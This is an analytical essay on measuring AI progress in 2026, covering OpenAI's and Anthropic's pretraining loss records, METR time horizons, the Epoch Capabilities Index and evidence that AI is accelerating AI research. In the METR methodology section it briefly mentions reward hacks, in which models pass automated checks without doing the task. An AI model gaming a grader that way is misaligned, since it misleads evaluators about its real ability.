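Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits tied to loss. He acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one as a base model, before reinforcement learning, on the same unseen code from its own codebase. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) together give the values below. The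 last column converts each loss into perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Pretraining hardly improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4 from March 2023. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, only matched it. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2.

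GPT-4.5's result was poor for its size. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, ten times the compute should remove about a third of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5 cut GPT-4's loss by 0.034, which would be a third only if the floor were about 0.81, and OpenAI has since reached losses well below that. Either OpenAI used the extra compute badly or the slope that researchers measured on ordinary text is wrong for OpenAI's code. Either way, the disappointment of 2025 had some basis in the loss and didn't come only from users failing to notice an improvement.

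Pachocki also matches levels of loss to abilities. By his account, GPT-3.5 brought fluent conversation, GPT-4 useful step-by-step reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has so far made all his matches in hindsight, so the record is much better evidence about pretraining than about what the next model will be able to do.

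### METR's two straight lines

Two days after OpenAI published, Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted METR's trend to the record. It consists of two straight lines that meet at a break date *c*:

L(t) = L(c) + 0.022 × (c − t) before the break,

L(t) = L(c) − 0.156 × (t − c) after it.

Here *t* is the release date in years. The fit has four adjustable numbers and puts the break in February 2026. METR reported that loss was falling about seven times faster than before (0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1). A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and under eight months at the later one.

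Four adjustable parameters are a lot to fit to 13 models, and METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The points also aren't independent. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that they probably share the same or nearly the same base model, which would make them one pretraining result plotted three times. The later line covers only nine months.

The recent fall is still hard to dismiss. An error of 0.02 at one end of the later line would change its slope only to about 0.13 or 0.18 a year. Even without a fitted line, the records show that OpenAI has cut its loss by about 0.14 since o3, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

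The factor of seven is much less certain because it depends on dividing by a very small number. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 makes the ratio 4 and one of 0.016 makes it 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A straight line also fits the early years badly. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by 0.08 in three and a half years, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by that much. OpenAI had one large early improvement followed by a long flat stretch, so a forecaster who started the chart at GPT-4 would get a ratio far higher than seven.

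Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that research is going seven times faster. The value of a given fall depends on the lowest loss a model could reach on this code, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows what that is. Using the slope from the corrected Hoffmann formula, which may not suit code, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 4 times as much computing if the lowest possible loss is 0.3, and about 34 times as much if it is 0.6.

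### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

One explanation is that AI now speeds up the research that improves pretraining. This would matter most to forecasters, because better AI could then speed up research further. But Pachocki seems to place most of that effect in the future. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, discovered with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. AI may still have helped somewhat in 2025 and 2026, but the forecast would be odd if AI had already caused the steepest fall in the company's record.

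In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic account. gw treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and followed up with larger runs on computing it had not been using for pretraining. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this account is true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

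From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or about 0.05 a year. The chart would look much as it does if OpenAI's researchers had been making discoveries at a steady pace and the company had put almost none of them into its base models until 2026. In that case, loss should go back to falling by about 0.05 a year once the backlog runs out. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take over a year, compared with less than five months at the 2026 pace.

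Other doubts concern the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the record may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.903 is then equivalent to 0.903 × 0.95 ≈ 0.858 on the old scale, and a real improvement of about 0.05 would show up as a fall of less than 0.01. The change of tokenizer might explain part of the flat stretch. It can't explain the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again. To produce that whole fall with no improvement in the model, the new tokenizer would have to cut the code into 18% more tokens.

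Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. But all the models were tested on the same code, so a few unusually hard passages would raise every model's loss and hardly affect the comparison. The kind of text used for the test is a more serious problem. Raschka suspects that some gains in pretraining come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. Adding more code would lower loss more on OpenAI's codebase than on, say, medical papers, so the record would exaggerate how much the models had improved in general.

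OpenAI could settle most of this with data it probably has. Raschka asks for the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up pretraining research | Loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster | When each improvement was found, and how much AI contributed |
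| Two years of stored-up improvements | The fall slows to about 0.05 a year | Small models trained with the methods known in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Larger training runs | Loss follows computing closely | Loss plotted against training FLOP |
| A new tokenizer | The break shrinks when loss is counted per character | Loss per character for all 13 models |
| A small or narrow test set | The break is weaker on other text | The same models on several large sets of unseen text |

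### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 to the most capable system the company uses internally. Readers can compare the shape of this curve with OpenAI's only roughly, since the same improvement in a model may lower loss by different amounts on different text. They can't compare the heights of the curves, because each company uses its own units and its own test text, and some text is easier to predict. A model with a loss of 0.8 on repetitive code may be worse than one with a loss of 1.5 on novels.

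METR added Anthropic's curve to its analysis and, as Techkoll reports, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That favours gw's explanation, because if AI tools, which both companies had, were the main cause, the two curves would probably show similar breaks. OpenAI's break is sharper largely because the company had done so badly before.

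Anthropic's progress did not depend on enormous training runs either. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Better methods must have produced much of that progress, although the disclosure doesn't show whether people or AI found them.

### What loss leaves out

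Reinforcement learning took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and Kaplan finds the same pattern at Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the other three OpenAI models but scores 137, below both o1 and o3.

These scores explain why GPT-4.5 seemed a letdown. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither model had reasoning training, so better pretraining was still improving the models. But by the end of 2024, before GPT-4.5 came out, reinforcement learning had already taken o1 15.5 points above GPT-4o. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. None of that gain appears in OpenAI's loss curve.

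Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good base model guarantees some level of ability, and later training can add a great deal. Pachocki accepts the main point, stating that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

A model with a lower loss isn't always more accurate, even at predicting text, because loss also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, proves this for perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. If there are only two possible next tokens each time, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always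 gives its choice 99% has a higher loss, 0.70, because loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Base models usually have sensible levels of confidence, so this probably matters little for OpenAI's record, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences in loss.

METR found no break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index to match the one in 2026, although both should have turned upwards if better base models make better finished models. In a note on 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this may be because models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so progress in this skill raises scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much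 of their capability comes from the base model and how much from this skill.

This explains 2024 and 2025 easily. It explains 2026 only if gains from longer output slowed at about the time the base models improved, keeping the total on roughly the same trend line. That needn't be a complete coincidence, because a company that moves staff and computing from reinforcement learning to pretraining will slow one and speed up the other. Loss on OpenAI's code may instead exaggerate the improvement, which would be a simpler explanation. Giving every model the same short output limit would test METR's idea. If it is right, scores under that limit should show a break in early 2026.

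Capability indices also show breaks in trend, at different times for different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may just have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits, but if this is right, METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's extra speed is much too high.

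### Was there a wall?

Sutskever's statement was close to the truth about OpenAI. Its pretraining loss had hardly changed since GPT-4, and apart from GPT-4.5 it would hardly change for another year. The employees who found Orion disappointing were also right by their company's own measure. Impressions from inside the company were better evidence here than outsiders could have known, and Altman's denial was misleading about pretraining.

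Loss kept falling at Anthropic during OpenAI's flat stretch, and OpenAI's own loss later fell far below GPT-4.5's level, so the method had not reached its limit. OpenAI's three years without much improvement were followed by the fastest improvement on record. A forecaster who had extended its flat line at the end of 2025 would have been wrong within months.

The prediction of a wall failed even sooner as a forecast of capability. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about seven months before the reports came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all of them heavy on programming and mathematics, and linked it to reasoning models. The first of these models, o1, had been available in preview since September 2024. People who in November predicted a general stall had seen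 one source of progress run out while another was already producing faster gains.

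## Benchmark trends from 2019 to 2026

Tests of finished models measure the combined effect of all sources of progress, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A plateau in ability should therefore show up in them even if one of those sources is still improving. Two series are long enough to be useful: METR's time horizon, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and the ECI, which starts with models from 2022.

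### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), an early version of METR's paper on long software tasks, proposed the measure. To compute it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR thinks an expert doing similar work in their own job would be faster, because its contractors have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

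Each model then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and text. A computer scores the runs, more than a thousand for each model. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model passes the check without doing the task, and METR corrects those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 1 and these predictions:

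| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

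METR calculates the error bars by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples its tasks and runs at random, refits the curve, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the horizon might change with another set of similar tasks, but it treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times makes the intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Such corrections matter for estimating what a model can do today, but they hardly change the trend.

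### The time-horizon series

The original series doubled every 196 days. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, roughly doubling the number that take people eight hours or more. METR then calculated the doubling time from three starting dates.

| Start of trend | Doubling time, original tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, revised tasks (95% interval) | Growth per year, revised tasks |
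|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept the original results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the trend from 2019. It gave no intervals for the trend from 2024, which is based on few models.

Progress since 2024 is faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks, so the revision didn't create the acceleration, though it did change its size. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mostly because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The software that runs the tests also makes some difference. When METR ran the original tasks on a new system, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude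 Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found nothing systematic in the task-by-task differences, but they are a reason not to read much into one model's result.

These are some of the leading models' horizons on the revised tasks:

| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
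| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months. Each model's interval overlaps the next model's, except between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The long rise is therefore clear, but the size of any single step after early 2025 is uncertain. Part of the early rise may reflect the uneven scale that Fithian found.

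By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, METR was running out of hard tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Cotra, who works there, explains that the confidence intervals become very wide as a test nears saturation. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. For the next six months, the best-known chart of AI progress could not have shown whether progress above 16 hours was plateauing or accelerating.

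Kinniment and colleagues restored the series on 20 November with a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This rate falls between January's figures for the trends since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

The update is good evidence against a plateau because the trend continued on much harder tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the exact rate of progress. METR had already estimated rather than measured human times for most of its long tasks, and the new task lengths are also estimates. If people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the update overstates progress by one doubling, or 3.6 months. The same proportional error across all tasks would not change the growth rate, but people probably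 estimate a month's work less accurately than an hour's.

### How the ECI merges benchmarks

METR has to keep writing harder tasks, whereas Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. But few models have taken the same tests, which makes them hard to compare. Giving a 2022 model and a 2026 model the same test reveals little, because the newer model would get nearly everything right on a test from 2022 and the older one would get nearly everything wrong on a test from 2026.

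Epoch AI borrows its solution from school examinations, where item response theory compares pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which says how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an easy test and a hard one show how much the two tests differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common.

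On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 95%. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between them. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 80.

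The formula also shows why errors in estimated ability grow near a test's ceiling. On the invented benchmark, an error of one percentage point in a score of 50% shifts the estimate by 0.4 points, while the same error at 95% shifts it by about 2. A new record is therefore uncertain unless the index includes some tests that the best model still often fails. A lack of such tests stopped METR's series in May. The ECI is less vulnerable because any one of its dozens of benchmarks can supply the difficult questions.

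The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, about 6 points higher and more than five months ahead of that trend. This compares only two models, and GPT-5 may itself have been a little above or below the trend, but there is no sign of levelling off.

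### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Both series look steeper from 2024, and Epoch AI tested whether that impression is right in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

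Epoch AI compared the curves by testing their predictions on held-out data, which was never done for the Wharton sigmoid. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the curve's prediction error over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best. It repeated the whole analysis with four versions of the data, partly because a company can seem to be progressing faster just because it releases models more often.

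On the three measures where progress had sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers haven't targeted with reinforcement learning. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. If the training explanation is right, the acceleration is limited to the kinds of work developers train for and is much less general than it appears from the ECI.

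Several steadily steepening curves fit the data almost as well as the two straight lines, but the forecasts differ greatly. Extending the lines gives continued progress at the new pace, while extending a hyperbola gives progress that keeps getting faster until the formula breaks down. Epoch AI says the data can't determine the growth rate, and its study came out in April 2026, before the latest models.

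The best fit also relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody forecasting the ECI that June could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, even with good data and all eight formulas. The study explains a past change well, but a similar study run in mid-2024 would not have predicted it.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of a later speed-up at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

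The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its overall judgement, METR put the speed-up at about twofold on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Some of the evidence came from internal models, which outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), says the public models alone were compatible with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the new data points rule out the single jump, but they still fit dprkay's mixture of a jump and a smaller change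 in slope.

The estimate also depends on whose models METR includes, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis covers all developers. According to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If 1.4 is right and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI's own contribution is a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so this result would hardly be a surprise.

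METR thinks that factors other than AI helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI-assisted research is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Some summaries describe this claim more broadly. Anthropic redacted the passages that give METR's reasons, so outsiders can't check the argument. According to METR, the company said the redactions protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible motive.

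Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the claim would require without having taken part in the project or seen the full report. Progress comes from both computing and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles from 2 to 4 while computing still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

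Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so tripling their speed wouldn't triple the rate of discovery. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes 4 or 9 times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, and Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

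Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm much, because almost any large speed-up the staff reported would have fitted some reasonable version of the calculation. Programmers in METR's first trial overstated their speed-up by a factor of 1.5, and if the staff made the same mistake, their actual speed-up would be about 8. The calculation is just as uncertain, since its starting range of 4 to 9 falls to about 3 to 5 if labour accounts for two-thirds of discovery instead of half.

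Anthropic has been slightly more cautious about its own progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Days before METR published its report, the company told investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks it already has.

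In nostalgebraist's more mundane explanation, each company sped up once, and Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, METR's charts for Anthropic alone would appear to show a second acceleration in AI only because Anthropic went through the first one later.

The size of Anthropic's speed-up fits well with reinforcement learning as the cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models across the industry improved two to three times as fast as other models, at a time when few people credited AI with doing research. Anthropic's speed-up, a factor of 1.9, is no larger, so its size alone is not evidence of a new cause. METR also acknowledges that the acceleration began partly for other reasons, which could include reinforcement learning.

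The timing fits less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason before answering, came out in February 2025 and scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning was evidently producing gains at Anthropic at least eight months before the break. nostalgebraist could reply that the company increased it sharply only later. That may be true, but checking it would require Anthropic's monthly spending on reinforcement learning, the kind of figure companies keep from their competitors.

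Future scores can help separate the explanations. If AI research assistants are the cause, OpenAI, which also has them, should show a second speed-up after the one in 2024, and Anthropic's line should steepen again as its assistants improve. If nostalgebraist is right, both companies should stay on roughly their present lines until someone finds another new method. But a steady line wouldn't completely rule out a large contribution from AI. Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more every year just to keep progress at the same pace.

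### How quickly a plateau would show

AI had not reached a plateau on either main series, the time horizon or the ECI, by November 2026, because the best models were still improving on both. If progress had stopped in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people, the time horizon would have stayed at about 3.6 hours and the best ECI score at about 150. The disagreements over whether Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, and why, are about how fast ability is rising.

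A plateau that began last month would be invisible. Suppose that the best model's horizon stopped growing today and that METR's measurement had an upper limit 2.2 times its central estimate, as it did for GPT-5. The old trend, doubling every 3.6 months, would pass that limit only after

3.6 × log₂(2.2) ≈ 4 months.

With an interval like the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, detecting a plateau would take nearly nine months. A slowdown is harder to detect. If the doubling time lengthened to 7.2 months, the gap would grow half as fast, and both waits would double.

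The ECI would take about as long to show a slowdown. Six months without a new record would leave the best score 7 points below a trend of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 was about that far above the trend, so the gap could be ordinary variation. After a year, the gap would be 14 points, and a forecaster would need a good explanation to still deny that progress had slowed.

None of this helps predict a break in the trend next year. The data up to mid-2024 did not show how much reasoning models would speed up progress, and today's data could also fail to show that a method is about to stop working.

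## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

A real trend on a benchmark can still mislead people about the work they care about. A measure has construct validity if it captures the ability people think it measures. METR's time horizon measures performance on METR's software tasks, but many readers treat it as a measure of how much skilled work AI can do.

Critics who say that benchmarks flatter AI may mean that AI is worse at real work than its scores suggest, which is a gap in level. They may also mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work, which is a gap in slope. A gap in level delays a forecast by a fixed amount. If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the benchmark figure and both double every 3.6 months, real work stays

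3.6 × log₂(10) ≈ 12 months

behind. If the horizon on real work doubles only every 7.2 months, it takes two years to gain what the benchmark gains in one and four years to gain what the benchmark gains in two, so the delay keeps growing.

### What METR's tasks can show

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, list five questions to ask before trusting a measure like the time horizon. They assume that the answer to the first three is yes: the tasks are representative of real ones, one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty can describe the results, and the time a task takes people means the same thing for every task and was measured well. They then test whether that time predicts AI success and whether equal jumps in it mean equal gains in ability. Because they assume the tasks are representative, their results can't show whether METR's tasks resemble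 real work.

Across all 228 tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI's success well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes METR's scale uneven. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. A forecaster who extends METR's line to tasks that take months or years has to assume that difficulty does keep rising at that rate.

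Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise. The horizon calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in the straight line on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each of the 26 AI models an ability score based on which tasks it solved and how difficult those tasks were. After rescaling, these scores match METR's original chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. The chart is therefore a good record of overall skill on this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

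For other kinds of work, the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI is much weaker. METR found little correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding video. Fithian and Nguyen report that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time to be a poor predictor of AI's success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Time horizons are almost useless when success depends only weakly on task length. In METR's formula, the exponent *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, an improvement that multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.5 also multiplies its horizon by 1.5. When *b* is 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a modest gain looks like almost six doublings. AI could be getting steadily better at office work without having a meaningful time horizon for it. The result from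 Mertens and colleagues is therefore a reason to choose another measure for such work, but it doesn't show that AI does the work badly.

### Scales without fixed units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but in a maths test marked out of 10, the difference in ability between pupils who score 4 and 6 may be larger or smaller than the difference between those who score 6 and 8. Nor is a pupil who scores 6 50% better at maths than one who scores 4.

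Drawing a conclusion from a benchmark score means inferring a skill from the score, then inferring the ability people care about from that skill. Even if both relationships are fairly loose, a higher score still probably means more ability. But the size of a difference in scores reflects the size of the difference in ability only if both relationships are nearly exact. For example, faster runners tend to be better footballers, other things being equal, but we can't work out how much better they are from how much faster they run.

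The ECI has the same problem, since its spacing depends on the formula that turns scores into points. Lewis adds that test designers write benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so a change in how they do this can look like a change in AI. The ECI and the time horizon both seemed to accelerate in 2024. Lewis thinks a shared flaw in the tests could explain both accelerations, though most people take the two measures as confirming each other.

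Many forecasts don't need units of constant size. A forecast of a plateau, for example, depends only on the order of the models. A forecast that AI will finish half of METR's 100-hour tasks by a certain date can also be right or wrong regardless of how much ability an hour represents. Lewis's argument is a problem for statements such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last". METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic applies to one index, and the same models could show a different speed-up on another reasonable index.

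The objection is also weaker when the measure is closer to what people want to know. A runner's 100-metre time is a good measure of their speed because it is almost the same thing. For a company that wants to hand research tasks to AI, the nearest equivalent is the share of its own tasks that AI completes.

### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Naam converted the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR-style time horizons at 80% success and compared them with the horizons for work inside each company. The converted horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

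Naam also gives 26.7 hours as the benchmark horizon of the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These larger ratios are less informative because they compare one company's work with what may be another company's model.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that the company uses an AI classifier to determine whether an agent succeeded at a task that a researcher gave it. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. The company updated the method for a November follow-up of the same title (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the new success rates count only work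 that agents finished without human intervention.

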